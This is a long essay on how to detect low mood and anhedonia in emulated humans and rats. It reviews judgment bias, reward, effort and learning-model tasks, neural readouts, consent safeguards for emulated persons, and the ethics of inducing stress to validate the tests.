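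Living people don't always report their feelings accurately. *Approach–Avoidance Conflict Paradigms in Animal and Human Studies of Anxiety* lists faulty recall and the wish to make a good impression among the weaknesses of anxiety questionnaires. An emulated person has stronger reasons to please the operator, who can pause, edit or delete them. They might hide a low mood for fear that it would end the project, or exaggerate one to get better surroundings. It would help if someone with no power over the emulation collected the answers and kept them from the operator unless the emulated person agreed to share them.

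Depression can also change how people answer. *Cognitive and Neural Aspects of Information Processing in Major Depressive Disorder* points out that depressed people may be more willing to report a negative meaning even if they don't perceive the situation more negatively.

An emulated person can also be sincerely wrong about their mood. Some stroke patients insist that a paralyzed arm works normally, and a fault in an emulation's self-monitoring could similarly make someone deny a low mood. If language and memory work but the systems that sustain mood don't, the person might fluently describe how they used to feel. The operator can check for such faults by asking the person about things that are easy to verify, such as whether the room has become colder or their simulated heart is beating faster. Wrong answers would be a reason to distrust the person's reports of mood, while correct answers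 would be weaker evidence that those reports are accurate, since sensing a heartbeat and recognizing gloom may depend on different circuits.

### Ambiguous tones for people

*Translating a rodent measure of negative bias into humans* (Aylward, Hales and colleagues, 2019) adapted a rat version of the judgment bias test. Participants heard a 500 Hz or a 1,000 Hz tone and pressed one of two keys. The correct key earned £4 for one tone and £1 for the other. A wrong or slow press earned nothing and caused a delay of about three seconds. After 20 practice trials, participants heard both tones and an ambiguous 750 Hz tone 40 times each. The score was the proportion of ambiguous tones for which they pressed the £4 key.

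Thirty unmedicated people with symptoms of a mood or anxiety disorder pressed it 42 percent of the time, while 47 people without symptoms pressed it 53 percent of the time. The effect size was 0.73. Both groups got over 93 percent of the clear tones right, so poor hearing or inattention probably doesn't explain the difference.

In a second experiment, 47 people without symptoms did the task while expecting an occasional unpleasant shock to the wrist. Their anxiety ratings rose from 1.6 to 4.9 out of 10, but their choices did not change significantly (p = 0.06). Aylward and colleagues note that in rats, too, repeated stress shifted choices while brief restraint did not. A task unaffected by brief stress would be useful for detecting lasting mood, but the human result is close enough to significance that a larger experiment might have found an effect. Nearly all the participants had also done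 the task before.

The payoffs create another problem. The £4 key was correct for a random half of the ambiguous tones and the £1 key for the other half, so always pressing the £4 key earned an average of £2 per ambiguous tone, and always pressing the £1 key earned 50p. Anyone who works this out will look like an extreme optimist, whatever their mood. *Association Between a Directly Translated Cognitive Measure of Negative Bias* (Daniel-Watanabe, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2022) used the same payoffs with tilted lines instead of tones, and people who did better on a reasoning test made more optimistic choices.

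Their study had 990 online participants. Those with higher depression scores were less optimistic, but the correlation was only −0.13, so depression scores accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation. *The Effects of Negative Affect and Dispositional Pessimism on Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Davidson, Neville and colleagues, 2026) tested another 516 people, following a plan published in advance. Anxiety and depression each predicted slightly fewer optimistic choices when analysed separately, but neither did when analysed together, because the two overlap so much. Each extra point on the PHQ-8 depression scale went with about 0.3 percentage points fewer optimistic choices. Men chose optimistically 7 percentage points more often than women, about the same as the difference between people with no depressive symptoms and people with nearly the maximum score. People who described themselves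 as pessimists did not make significantly fewer optimistic choices, which makes "pessimistic" a questionable name for low scores on the task.

In *The Ambiguous Cue Task* (2024), Armbruster-Genç, Rammensee and colleagues failed to replicate earlier links between judgment bias and self-reported mood. Their 354 participants, mainly students, accepted or rejected bars whose length predicted winning or losing 50 cents. None of the ten questionnaire scales correlated significantly with responses to bars of intermediate length, and the largest correlation was 0.11. Several of the earlier studies had fewer than 70 participants, so their larger correlations may have been due to chance.

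### Ambiguous faces

Facial emotion tasks use a more familiar kind of ambiguity. The experimenter blends photographs of one person's happy and sad expressions in small steps, shows the blends in random order, and asks which emotion each one shows. The score is the point between happy and sad where the participant's answers change from "happy" to "sad". Davidson and colleagues cite earlier findings that people with mood disorders interpret ambiguous faces more negatively.

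An emulated person's answers would also depend on how well the emulation models the brain's face-processing areas and how the virtual display renders a mouth or an eyelid. The operator could ask the person to judge the age or identity of the same faces. If they can't do that either, their answers about emotion are weak evidence about their mood.

### The probabilistic reward task

Diego Pizzagalli and his colleagues introduced this task in 2005 to measure how strongly rewards influence people's choices. *Genetic moderation of the association between regulatory focus and reward responsiveness* describes the usual procedure:

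1. A cartoon face appears on a screen, and for a tenth of a second it has a mouth either 11.5 or 13 mm long.
2. The participant presses a key to say whether the mouth was short or long.
3. Some correct answers earn five cents. In each block of 100 trials, one mouth (the "rich" one) brings up to 30 rewards and the other (the "lean" one) up to 10. Nobody tells the participant about this difference.
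4. After three blocks, the experimenter calculates how far the participant has come to favor the rich answer.

The usual formula for this response bias is

response bias = ½ log₁₀ [(rich correct × lean wrong) ÷ (rich wrong × lean correct)].

Suppose a participant sees 50 mouths of each kind and identifies 43 rich and 32 lean ones correctly. The bias is ½ log₁₀ [(43 × 18) ÷ (7 × 32)], or 0.27. A participant who gets 38 of each right has a bias of 0. The two participants have almost the same overall accuracy (75 and 76 percent), so better eyesight doesn't explain the difference in bias. A related formula measures how well people tell the mouths apart, and an operator would need it to rule out a fault in the emulation's vision.

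*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that in the first study, people with many depressive symptoms and people with few both came to favor the rich answer, but the preference grew from the first block to the last only in those with few symptoms. Kangas, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) add in *Empirical validation of a touchscreen probabilistic reward task in rats* that depressed people typically have a weaker bias, and that a weaker bias goes with more anhedonia both at the time and later. Their rat version would let an operator run nearly the same test on emulated humans and emulated rats.

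### Choosing to work for money

Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009), in *Worth the 'EEfRT'?*, based a human task on Salamone's effort experiments with rats. On each trial, participants choose between an easy task and a hard one. The easy task is to press a button 30 times in 7 seconds with the index finger of the dominant hand, for a possible $1. The hard task is to press it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the other hand, for a possible $1.24 to $4.30. Before choosing, participants see the size of the larger prize and the chance (12, 50 or 88 percent) that a completed task will pay. The score is how often they choose the hard task at each chance of payment.

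Among 61 students, those with more symptoms of anhedonia tended to choose the hard task less often, but the correlation varied with the questionnaire and the odds. The main anhedonia questionnaire correlated with choices at 50 percent odds (−0.28) but hardly at all at 88 percent (−0.05), while the full depression questionnaire correlated significantly only at 88 percent (−0.29). Participants completed at least 96 percent of the tasks they started, so weakness doesn't explain their choices. An emulated human's muscles would have to tire realistically, as in the rat version.

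Later results are mixed. *Loss of effort in chronic low-back pain patients* cites a study in which depressed patients were less willing to make the effort. But *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation* found no difference in physical effort between non-patients with high and low anhedonia. The task may detect clinical depression better than it detects ordinary differences in how much people enjoy things.

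### A bridge from rats

The affective bias test, which Emma Robinson's group developed for rats, measures how mood during an experience affects later memory of it. *Rapid-acting antidepressant drugs modulate affective bias in rats* describes the procedure. Over four sessions, a rat learns to find food in two digging materials, which are presented in separate sessions and hide the same amount. Before its sessions with one of the materials, the rat receives a treatment that changes its state. It then chooses between the two materials 30 times. Hinchcliffe and colleagues used a similar test on the rats they tickled.

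If the rat prefers the material from its untreated sessions, the treatment has apparently given it a more negative memory of an equal reward. The stress hormone corticosterone produces this negative bias. Hinchcliffe, Stuart and colleagues (2017), in *Further validation of the affective bias test*, found a positive bias with the antidepressant venlafaxine.

An operator could give an emulated person a similar test by letting them learn one symbol on each of two days, with equal rewards, and later asking them to choose between the symbols. The choice would be evidence about their mood on those days, even if that mood had since passed. But the test compares the two days, so someone who felt equally low on both should show no preference. Thirty choices are also few for testing one individual, because a person with no preference would choose a given symbol ten times or fewer in about 5 percent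 of tests.

The same task may measure different things in two species. Pike, Lowther and Robinson (2021), in *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry*, note that rats work for food and people for money, and that they may solve similar-looking tasks differently. They therefore put construct validity above face validity.

### How well the tasks separate depressed people from healthy ones

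*Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers* (Halahakoon, Kieslich and colleagues, 2020) combined 48 studies, with 1,767 depressed and 1,387 healthy people in total. The overall effect size was 0.35 (95 percent confidence interval 0.21 to 0.48), but the effect varied with what the task measured. The last column of the table assumes normally distributed scores and a cut-off that 90 percent of healthy people pass.

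| What the task measures | Effect size | Depressed people it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism about ambiguous tones (Aylward and colleagues) | 0.73 | 29% |
| Bias toward the more rewarded answer | 0.64 | 26% |
| Learning from rewards | 0.35 | 18% |
| Weighing rewards against costs or risks | 0.31 | 17% |
| Speeding up for a reward | 0.08 (not significant) | 12% |

A cut-off that flags 10 percent of healthy people would catch 10 percent of depressed people by chance, so the last task is almost useless here. The 0.64 for reward bias comes from only six studies, and its interval runs from 0.27 to 1.02. Halahakoon and colleagues also found signs that small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished. A typical study had a 22 percent chance of detecting a real effect. Halahakoon and colleagues recommend 133 people per group, but the studies averaged 33.

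The result for learning looks especially doubtful. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task*, published in 2026, found that people with anhedonic traits were as good as others at learning which of three options gave the most reward. It also cites a later meta-analysis in which people with mood and anxiety disorders learned from rewards at almost the same rate as healthy people (a difference of −0.02). The reward bias result is more promising, but the test misses three-quarters of depressed people, so a normal score can't rule out depression.

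### When the person and the tasks disagree

Suppose an emulated woman says she feels fine. Her scores, all invented, look like this:

| Measure | Before the scan | As an emulation |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 score | 5 | 4 |
| Pressed the £4 key for ambiguous tones | 55% | 30% |
| Correct on clear tones | 96% | 95% |
| Bias toward the rich answer | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Chose the hard task at 50 percent odds | 45% | 15% |

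The emulated person may be hiding a low mood or failing to notice one. She may also have stopped caring about money, since an emulation might have nothing to spend it on. Not caring about money would lower all three task scores, so their agreement is weaker evidence of low mood than it seems.

The operator should first repeat the tasks with a reward the emulated person can use, such as extra minutes on a call to her sister. If her scores recover, they were low because the reward was money. If they stay low, an outsider could interview her in confidence, and an answer different from what she told the operator would suggest that she had been trying to please the operator. If she still says she is well, her daily life may show whether her mood is low. Someone who has stopped playing the music she used to play every evening has probably lost some interest in it, whatever she reports.

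Her brain activity could provide further evidence, especially if researchers had scanned her responses to rewards while she was alive. *Meta-analysis of reward processing in major depressive disorder reveals distinct abnormalities* (Ng, Alloy and Smith, 2019) combined 41 imaging studies and found that depressed people responded to rewards more weakly in the ventral striatum, a region involved in motivation, and more strongly in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to evaluate outcomes. If she showed both changes for a reward she had chosen herself, it would be more likely that her mood was low. But these are average differences between groups, so her brain activity could not show on its own whether her mood was low.

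The opposite case, in which she says she is miserable but her task scores are normal, is easier to handle. Suppose the operator, after listening to her, puts the chance of low mood at 70 percent. If the task detects 26 percent of depressed people and 90 percent of healthy people score normally on it, a normal score lowers that chance only to 66 percent, so the operator should act on what she says.

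### Comparing a person with their earlier self

Scores from before the scan can serve as a baseline that removes the effects of differences between people, such as sex and reasoning ability, provided the scores are stable enough. When Armbruster-Genç and colleagues retested 109 people after two weeks, the scores correlated between 0.61 and 0.69. Consistency within a single session was much higher (above 0.90), so the bias probably changes from week to week. With a retest correlation of 0.65 and a real shift of 0.73 standard deviations, comparing people with their earlier scores would catch 34 percent of low moods, instead of 29 percent without a baseline. Averaging scores from several sessions before the scan should help more.

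Practice limits how well an emulated person's scores can be compared with their scores from before the scan, because they remember the earlier sessions and may have worked out the payoffs since. Running each test from a saved state would prevent further practice effects, but it wouldn't erase what the person learned before the scan. A better check is to retest living people after the same interval and see how much their scores change.

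The new situation is harder to allow for. Someone who wakes to find that they are an emulation, perhaps with their original body dead and their family out of reach, has good reason to feel low. A drop in their scores might then reflect grief, a fault in the emulation, or both. If their mood lifts after they have talked to their family and settled in, grief is the more likely cause. The scores from before emulation may also be misleading if the person was seriously ill when they took the tests. In that case, an emulation that matched them could be in a poor state from the start.

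### Consent and stopping

Unlike a rat, an emulated person can refuse to be tested. Consent given before the scan is useful evidence of what the person wanted, but they could not have known what being an emulation would be like. The operator should therefore ask again once the emulation is running. Their agreement means little if they believe that refusing will lead to deletion. An outside body should guarantee that it won't, and the person should be able to contact that body without going through the operator.

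Some tasks also depend on withholding information from participants. In the probabilistic reward task, participants don't know that one answer is rewarded more often. Davidson and colleagues told their participants that a small bonus depended on a correct answer, although everyone received it. An operator can ask an emulated person to agree in advance to have some details withheld until afterward. Misleading them about anything that affects their safety or survival would be wrong, and it would also make their later answers less trustworthy.

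The person also needs a way to stop the test immediately, without the operator's approval. Stopping the test should be separate from pausing the emulation, because someone who is tired of the task may still want to keep running for the rest of the day. Each restored run needs the same control, because a copy that remembers agreeing to the test may feel differently when it realizes that its own run is the one due to end.

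Refusing a test shouldn't count as a symptom, because a person who declines the effort task may be depressed or may think that pressing a button 100 times for a dollar or two isn't worth the time. If the person can't communicate well enough to consent, the operator should follow any instructions the person left before the scan, limit testing to what might help them, and treat turning away or other signs of distress as a request to stop.

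## Estimating anhedonia from choices and internal activity

If an emulated rat chooses the better of two levers less often than before, it may be finding each food pellet less rewarding, learning more slowly, or choosing more randomly. Only the first is anhedonia. Researchers try to tell these apart by fitting a mathematical model of learning to the subject's choices, trial by trial. With a living subject, they usually have only the choices, but the operator of an emulation can also look for the model's quantities in its internal activity.

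### The learning rule

The usual model gives each option a value, Q, which is how much reward the subject expects from it. After each choice, the value of the chosen option moves part of the way toward the reward it just produced:

Q ← Q + α(ρr − Q)

Here r is the reward, for example 1 if a pellet arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The reward sensitivity ρ is how much a pellet is worth to the subject. The part in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the value each time. The rule has the same form as the mood update rule, but it tracks the value of a single option.

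A second formula turns values into choices between options A and B:

P(choose A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

The consistency β measures how closely choices follow value. At β = 0 the subject chooses at random, and at a high β it almost always chooses the higher-value option.

Anhedonia corresponds most naturally to a low ρ. A rat with a low α may value pellets as much as ever but take longer to learn where they come from.

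### Why choices cannot separate sensitivity from consistency

Suppose all values start at 0. Halving ρ then halves every value at every step, and doubling β cancels the change exactly, so choices depend only on the product β × ρ. If a rat's values for two levers differ by 0.4 and its β is 3, the difference times β is 1.2, and the rat chooses the better lever 77 percent of the time. For a second rat with half the ρ, the values differ by 0.2, but if its β is 6, the result is still 1.2. The two rats have the same chance of making any given sequence of choices, so running more trials won't help distinguish them.

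A rat that has lost interest in pellets can therefore look exactly like a rat that presses carelessly. One way to tell them apart is to make each pellet require effort, which ρ does not affect. If a pellet takes effort c, working for it is worth ρr − c, and choices depend on β × ρ and β × c. Carelessness lowers both products, while anhedonia lowers only β × ρ, assuming that effort has not become more unpleasant.

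### Separating sensitivity from learning rate

Learning rate and sensitivity are easier to separate, but only with the right data. After n rewards in a row, an option that started at 0 has the value

Q = ρ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ).

The table compares a slow learner with full sensitivity (α = 0.1, ρ = 1) and a fast learner with reduced sensitivity (α = 0.3, ρ = 0.67). The last two columns give the probability that each learner chooses this option over one worth nothing when β = 3.

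| Rewards so far | Value, slow learner | Value, less sensitive | Choice, slow learner | Choice, less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 57% | 65% |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 69% | 79% |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 88% | 88% |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 93% | 88% |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 95% | 88% |

After ten rewards, both animals have a value of about 0.65 and behave identically. Before that, the less sensitive animal does better, the opposite of what an operator looking for anhedonia would expect. The difference in sensitivity shows only in where the values settle, and even after 20 rewards, an 80 percent chance of detecting it requires about 500 choices from each animal. A living rat would keep learning during those choices, but an operator could save the emulation after the twentieth reward and collect the choices in separate runs restored from that save.

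### What anhedonia changes in people

In *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (2013), Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues applied this kind of model to 392 sessions of the probabilistic reward task, in which one of two answers pays more often. The sessions came from six datasets covering 313 people. Some were depressed, some had previously been depressed, and some had bipolar disorder but were stable at the time. The healthy volunteers included people under threat of electric shock and people given a low dose of pramipexole, a drug that probably reduces bursts of dopamine at this dose.

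The team compared four versions of the model. The best one assumed that people could blend the values for the two possible mouths, because it was hard to see which had appeared on the cartoon face. Among the 255 participants with complete questionnaires, those with more anhedonia had lower reward sensitivity (p = 0.005 after correction for eight comparisons). No measure of anhedonia was related to the learning rate. Pramipexole, by contrast, mainly lowered the learning rate, though only 24 people took part in that experiment.

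The estimates of sensitivity (ρ) and the learning rate (α) correlated at −0.41, partly because a higher ρ with a lower α can produce much the same choices. To check whether this trade-off had created the result, Huys and colleagues simulated all the sessions 70 times from the fitted model and repeated the analysis each time. Anhedonia was still linked to sensitivity (median p = 0.04) and not to the learning rate (median p = 0.71). But with a median of 0.04, close to half of the simulated datasets may have missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

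Huys and colleagues have stronger evidence about which parameter anhedonia affects than about whether that parameter can identify depressed people. Letting reward sensitivity differ between depressed and healthy people explained the data much better than letting the learning rate differ, but neither explained the data clearly better than assuming no difference. Their model had no separate parameter for choice consistency (β), so its "reward sensitivity" could equally be choice consistency, as they acknowledge. Because they estimated reward sensitivity from choices, it is closer to wanting than to liking.

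Later results conflict. *Computational phenotyping of brain-behavior dynamics underlying approach-avoidance conflict in major depressive disorder* found lower sensitivity to reward in depressed people, and found it again when the same people returned. In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, depressed participants with more anhedonia learned more slowly from rewards and were more sensitive to outcomes, the reverse of the 2013 pattern. Neither link held once the analysis included people without depression.

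The probabilistic reward task may also measure learning poorly. *Using Drift Diffusion and RL Models to Disentangle Effects of Depression* points out that the task's reward probabilities never change and are far apart, so a participant can do well by roughly noticing which answer is rewarded more often and choosing it whenever in doubt. Someone who does this isn't updating a value after every trial, so a learning rate fitted to their choices may describe a process that isn't happening.

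### Whether the estimates are stable

A parameter is useful for following one individual only if the fitting procedure can recover it accurately and it stays stable when nothing has changed. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026) tested both in 548 people who completed five tasks online. The researchers first simulated choices from known parameter values, then refitted the model to see whether it recovered them. It recovered most parameters well. The exception was reward sensitivity in a version of the reward bias task, where true and recovered values correlated at only 0.46.

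Two weeks later, 115 people repeated the tasks. Most parameters were at least fairly stable, but three of the four from the reward bias task had a retest reliability of zero. Parameters with the same name or role were only weakly related across tasks, and the links with symptoms were around 0.1. This version of the task used moving dots and told people which answer paid more, so the result does not directly show that the original is unreliable. But it used the kind of parameter that an operator would most want to interpret as anhedonia.

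Other studies found mixed reliability. Mkrtchian, Valton and Roiser (2023), in *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters*, tested 50 people twice, two weeks apart, and found good reliability for learning rates and fair reliability for sensitivities. In *Reliability of gamified reinforcement learning in densely sampled longitudinal assessments*, people played a learning game many times, and reliability was only 0.34 for reward sensitivity and 0.23 for the rate of learning from wins. Vrizzi, Najar and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral, computational and self-reported measures of reward and punishment sensitivity as predictors*, found that group averages replicated very well but individual scores did not.

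With a reliability of 0.34, comparing an individual with its own baseline would make detection worse, for the same reason as in the judgment bias test. Some of the instability could reflect real changes in mood, since a parameter that follows mood should change when mood does. Pike and colleagues note that showing this would require measuring mood and the parameter together, many times in each person.

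Practice can also change these estimates. According to *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task for Computational Psychiatry Research*, estimated sensitivity to reward and punishment almost tripled between the first session and one three days later, while the rate of learning from rewards fell. An emulated rat that was losing interest in food could look more sensitive to it each week because it was getting better at the task. Starting every test from a state saved before the rat had seen the task would prevent this.

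### Using response times in the judgment bias test

The diffusion model uses both the animal's choices and how long it took to make them. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence that starts between two boundaries, one for each response, and ends when the total reaches either boundary. The drift is the average direction and speed of the total. An animal can lean toward one response because the drift favors it or because the total starts closer to that response's boundary.

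Suppose a rat hears an ambiguous tone and can press one lever for a large reward or another for a small one. An ordinary rat starts midway, at a distance of 1 from each boundary, with no drift. If the large-reward boundary moves out to 1.5, the rat presses that lever 40 percent of the time instead of 50. A drift of −0.2 toward the small reward has the same effect on choices, but the two changes produce different response times, which the table gives in units of the ordinary rat's average decision time.

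| Rat | Chooses large-reward lever | Time to choose large | Time to choose small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Large-reward boundary farther away | 40% | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| Evidence drifts toward small reward | 40% | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Hales, Robinson and Houghton (2016), in *Diffusion Modelling Reveals the Decision Making Processes Underlying Negative Judgement Bias*, fitted this model to rats for the first time. One lever gave four pellets after one tone, and the other lever gave one pellet after a second tone. Each test session also included 40 trials with a tone midway between the two, with rewards assigned at random.

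Fifteen minutes of restraint just before the test had no effect on 11 rats. An anxiety-inducing drug made ten rats press the four-pellet lever less often at the midway tone, but did not change their choices at the trained tones. In a comparison with only five rats in each group, three weeks of daily restraint and isolation also made rats more pessimistic than before, and the effect persisted for three weeks after the stress ended.

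In the model, chronic stress moved the boundary for the large reward farther away but did not significantly change the drift. Hales and colleagues interpret the boundary as anticipation of the large reward and the drift as interpretation of the tone. If they are right, the stressed rats interpreted the tone much as before but anticipated the large reward less, which resembles anhedonia more than a negative bias in interpreting the tone.

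This idea is promising but has little support. The lower dose of the drug changed the drift and the small-reward boundary, while the higher dose changed the large-reward boundary. It is odd that two doses of one drug would produce the same behavior through different changes. Hales and colleagues then pooled the sessions and concluded that all of these changes contribute to negative bias. But their tests treated each session as independent, although nearly 200 sessions came from at most 16 rats. An emulation study would make the same mistake if it counted restored runs as separate animals.

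### Reading reward signals directly

Brief bursts of activity in dopamine neurons are roughly proportional to the prediction error, so an operator who can record these neurons in an emulation can estimate the learning rate α from them as well as from choices. Suppose an unexpected pellet makes the neurons fire ten extra spikes, and a second pellet from the same lever makes them fire nine. The prediction error has shrunk by a tenth, so α is 0.1. The estimate depends only on the ratio of the two responses, so the scale of the signal doesn't matter.

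The operator can also look for neurons whose activity follows the value of an option. Combining these two signals with choices can distinguish between explanations that choices alone cannot. The table gives invented results for an emulated rat tested before and after a month in a new virtual cage, under different assumptions about what might have changed in that time.

| What has changed | Spikes, first pellet | Spikes, second pellet | Final value signal | Choices after long training |
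|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 9 | 100% | Usual |
| Reward sensitivity down by a third | 6.7 | 6.0 | 67% | Less consistent |
| Consistency down by a third | 10 | 9 | 100% | Less consistent |
| Learning rate halved | 10 | 9.5 | 100% | Usual |
| Dopamine signal weakened by a third | 6.7 | 6.2 | 100% | Usual |

Reduced sensitivity to reward and less consistent choosing produce the same choices, but only reduced sensitivity lowers the value signal. A weaker dopamine signal slows learning, but the values eventually reach their old level. It is easy to mistake for anhedonia because it lowers the first response to a pellet by as much as reduced sensitivity does.

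These readings assume that the signals have the same roles in the rat as they have in the model, which the operator can test by changing them. In one restored run, the operator raises the value signals to their earlier level. If the rat's choices become consistent again, its values were the problem. In another, the operator strengthens the dopamine response without changing the pellet. The rat should learn faster but end with the same preferences. If neither change has the expected effect, the neurons probably don't have the roles the operator assigned them, even if their activity fits the equation well.

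Some evidence suggests that brain signals can be steadier than fitted parameters. In *The psychometric properties and clinical utility of neural measures of reward processing*, Amir, Holbrook and colleagues (2023) recorded an electrical response to reward from the scalps of 279 women, and found good retest reliability when they tested 187 of them again eight weeks later. This removes one obstacle to following an individual over time, though it doesn't show that the response measures anhedonia.

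### Persistent activity after an unpleasant event

Reward signals last for about a second, but a lasting negative state should produce activity that continues after the event that caused it. In *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025) looked for such activity in mice and humans. They used puffs of air to the eye, which are safe and which the human participants described as unpleasant. Both species blinked immediately and then kept their eyes partly closed for longer.

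Four volunteers received the puffs once during a saltwater infusion and once during a ketamine infusion, at a dose that makes people feel detached from their experience. Under ketamine they still blinked and noticed the puffs, but they mostly stopped describing them as unpleasant, and the slower eye closure shrank. In mice, the slower closure built up over a series of eight puffs and faded gradually afterward. The state affected more than their eyes, since the mice also sought rewards less for a while after a series of puffs.

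The team then recorded from electrodes implanted in the brains of people with epilepsy, and from thousands of neurons across the brains of mice. In both species, a signal of the puff spread across the brain almost immediately, and slower activity followed. Ketamine left the fast signal largely intact but shortened the slower activity. In mice, they found a weighted combination of neurons whose activity rose over the series of puffs and took tens of seconds to fade. Under ketamine, each puff still raised this activity briefly, but the increases no longer built up.

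A change in a single time constant, τ, explained most of this. Suppose each puff adds 1 to a state that decays exponentially, and the puffs come five seconds apart. With τ at 20 seconds, the state reaches 3.9 after eight puffs and is still at 2.4 ten seconds later. With τ at two seconds, it never exceeds 1.1 and is close to zero ten seconds after the last puff. The individual puffs are equally strong in both cases. (The numbers are illustrative.)

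Kauvar and colleagues used recordings from seven of the 14 implanted patients eligible for analysis. They chose patients whose slow eye closure fell under ketamine and recovered afterward, so the recordings can show what accompanies that change in behavior, but not how often ketamine produces it. Ketamine also shortened the response of mice to a neutral tone, so persistent activity may be necessary for emotion without being specific to it.

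Tens of seconds is also far too short for a mood. An operator could use the same method over emulated days, looking for a combination of neurons whose activity changes after a run of events, such as a week of better food, and returns to normal slowly. To test whether this activity affects behavior, the operator could shift it toward its pattern in good conditions during a restored run and see whether a listless rat begins to work for food again. This is more specific than ketamine, which alters activity in much of the brain, and it does not require making any animal feel worse.

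### What a readout depends on

Parameters such as reward sensitivity are defined only within a model. *Anhedonia and Anxious Arousal Are Associated With Distinct Expectations* fitted a different model, in which people also estimate how changeable their surroundings are. In that model, people with more anhedonia started out expecting less change. The simpler rule has no parameter for this expectation, so someone using it might attribute the expectation's effects to the learning rate. An operator who reports that an emulation's ρ has fallen should therefore name the model and the task, and check whether a rival model explains the same choices equally well.

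Interpreting internal signals also depends on behavior or report. Researchers call the activity of a group of neurons a value signal because it predicts what an animal will choose, not because anything in the neurons themselves marks them as carrying value. Kauvar and colleagues connect slow activity with unpleasantness because people told them when the puffs stopped being unpleasant, and they extend this to mice because the behavior and activity are alike. If an operator trains a program to recognize low mood from sucrose preference, the program will have every weakness of the sucrose test and may detect thirst instead of low mood.

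Access to every neuron also makes false discoveries easy. With 20 days of recordings from thousands of neurons, some weighted combination of their activity will almost certainly separate the days labeled "good" from those labeled "bad" without error, even if the operator assigned the labels by tossing a coin. The operator therefore has to check that the combination also predicts the labels of days not used to find it. Those days should come from a different period, since neighboring days resemble each other for many reasons besides mood.

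A combination of neural signals that works in one animal may not work in another, because two rats do not have matching neurons. Kauvar and colleagues found their combinations separately in each mouse and each person, so their results show that similar patterns occur in both species, but not whether weights from one brain would work in another. Copies restored from the same snapshot have the same neurons, so a readout should transfer between them at first. It may stop working as each copy learns and its connections change. An operator who found a signal of low interest in food in the first emulated week should therefore check it against the rat's actual willingness to work for food before relying on it in the tenth.

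## Whether to induce chronic stress in emulations to validate the tests

To measure how often a test detects low mood in emulations, researchers have to run it on emulations in a low mood. The obvious way to produce that mood is to copy the weeks of chronic mild stress that experimenters use on rats. If emulations can feel, this would cause the harm that the test should help to prevent. The stress would be harmless only if they can't feel, and then there would be no suffering for the test to detect.

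### What a stressed emulation would add

An operator can measure a test's false-alarm rate using only contented emulations, but measuring its sensitivity requires positive controls, which are cases that presumably have the condition. Suppose a sucrose preference test raises false alarms in 10 percent of contented emulations, and the operator sees a 20 percent chance that a particular emulation is in a low mood. If the test catches 56 percent of low moods, as the published rat results suggest when taken at face value, a normal score lowers that chance to 11 percent. If a fault in the emulation means that the test catches only 10 percent, a normal score leaves the chance at 20 percent. Without positive controls, the operator doesn't know which case applies.

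Stressing emulations would only partly show whether the tests work, because the stress might not lower every emulation's mood. According to *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, about two-thirds of mice change their behavior after repeated attacks by an aggressive mouse, while the rest are relatively resistant. If emulations did the same, a test that caught 56 percent of low moods would flag about 41 percent of the stressed emulations. A test that caught only 41 percent of low moods would flag just as many if the stress had affected every emulation. Testing twenty emulations, each from a different brain, would also give a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and six weeks of stress for each would total 840 emulated days.

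### The burden of each procedure

The table lists the procedures from lightest to heaviest. Threats that the animal can't escape rank as heavier than those it can avoid, and the ranking then depends on intensity and duration. The order is a judgment, and neighboring rows could reasonably change places.

| Rank | Procedure | Punisher | Deprivation or isolation | Inescapable threat | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
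| 1 | Watching behavior, reading brain activity | None | None | No | Continuous |
| 2 | Taste reactions, brief-access licking | A bitter taste, if used | None | No | Minutes |
| 3 | Sucrose preference | None | Sometimes hours without food or water | No | About 8 hours |
| 4 | Effort tests | None | Sometimes hunger | No | About an hour a session |
| 5 | Judgment bias with a smaller reward | Missed rewards | Sometimes hunger | No | Weeks of short sessions |
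| 6 | Judgment bias with air puffs | Avoidable puffs | Sometimes hunger | No | Weeks of short sessions |
| 7 | Helplessness with a bright light | Light | None | Yes | Short sessions |
| 8 | Tail suspension | Hanging by the tail | None | Yes | Minutes |
| 9 | Forced swim | Cool water | None | Yes | 20 minutes over two days |
| 10 | Repeated restraint | Confinement in a tube | None | Yes | 1 to 8 hours a day for about three weeks |
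| 11 | Chronic mild stress | Many minor stressors | Periods without food or water | Mostly | Weeks |
| 12 | Social defeat | Attacks by a larger mouse | None | Yes | 5 minutes a day for 10 days |
| 13 | Helplessness with inescapable shock | Electric shock | None | Yes | One or more sessions |

The figures for social defeat come from *Behavioral Animal Models and Neural-Circuit Framework of Depressive Disorder*, and the longer restraint sessions come from *Animal Models of Depression*. Someone who cared most about limiting the total time under stress would rank chronic mild stress last, because six weeks of it amounts to about 1,000 hours. Ten days of social defeat include only 50 minutes of attacks, although the mice also live beside their attackers behind a partition.

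Most of the tests an operator would want to run routinely don't involve an inescapable threat, so the burden of validating them would come mainly from inducing the low mood. Mohseni and Rafaiee (2025), in *Ethical challenges in depression research*, recommend replacing the forced swim and tail suspension tests with observations of nest building and social behavior. This would make testing gentler, but someone would still have to show that low mood changes those behaviors in an emulation.

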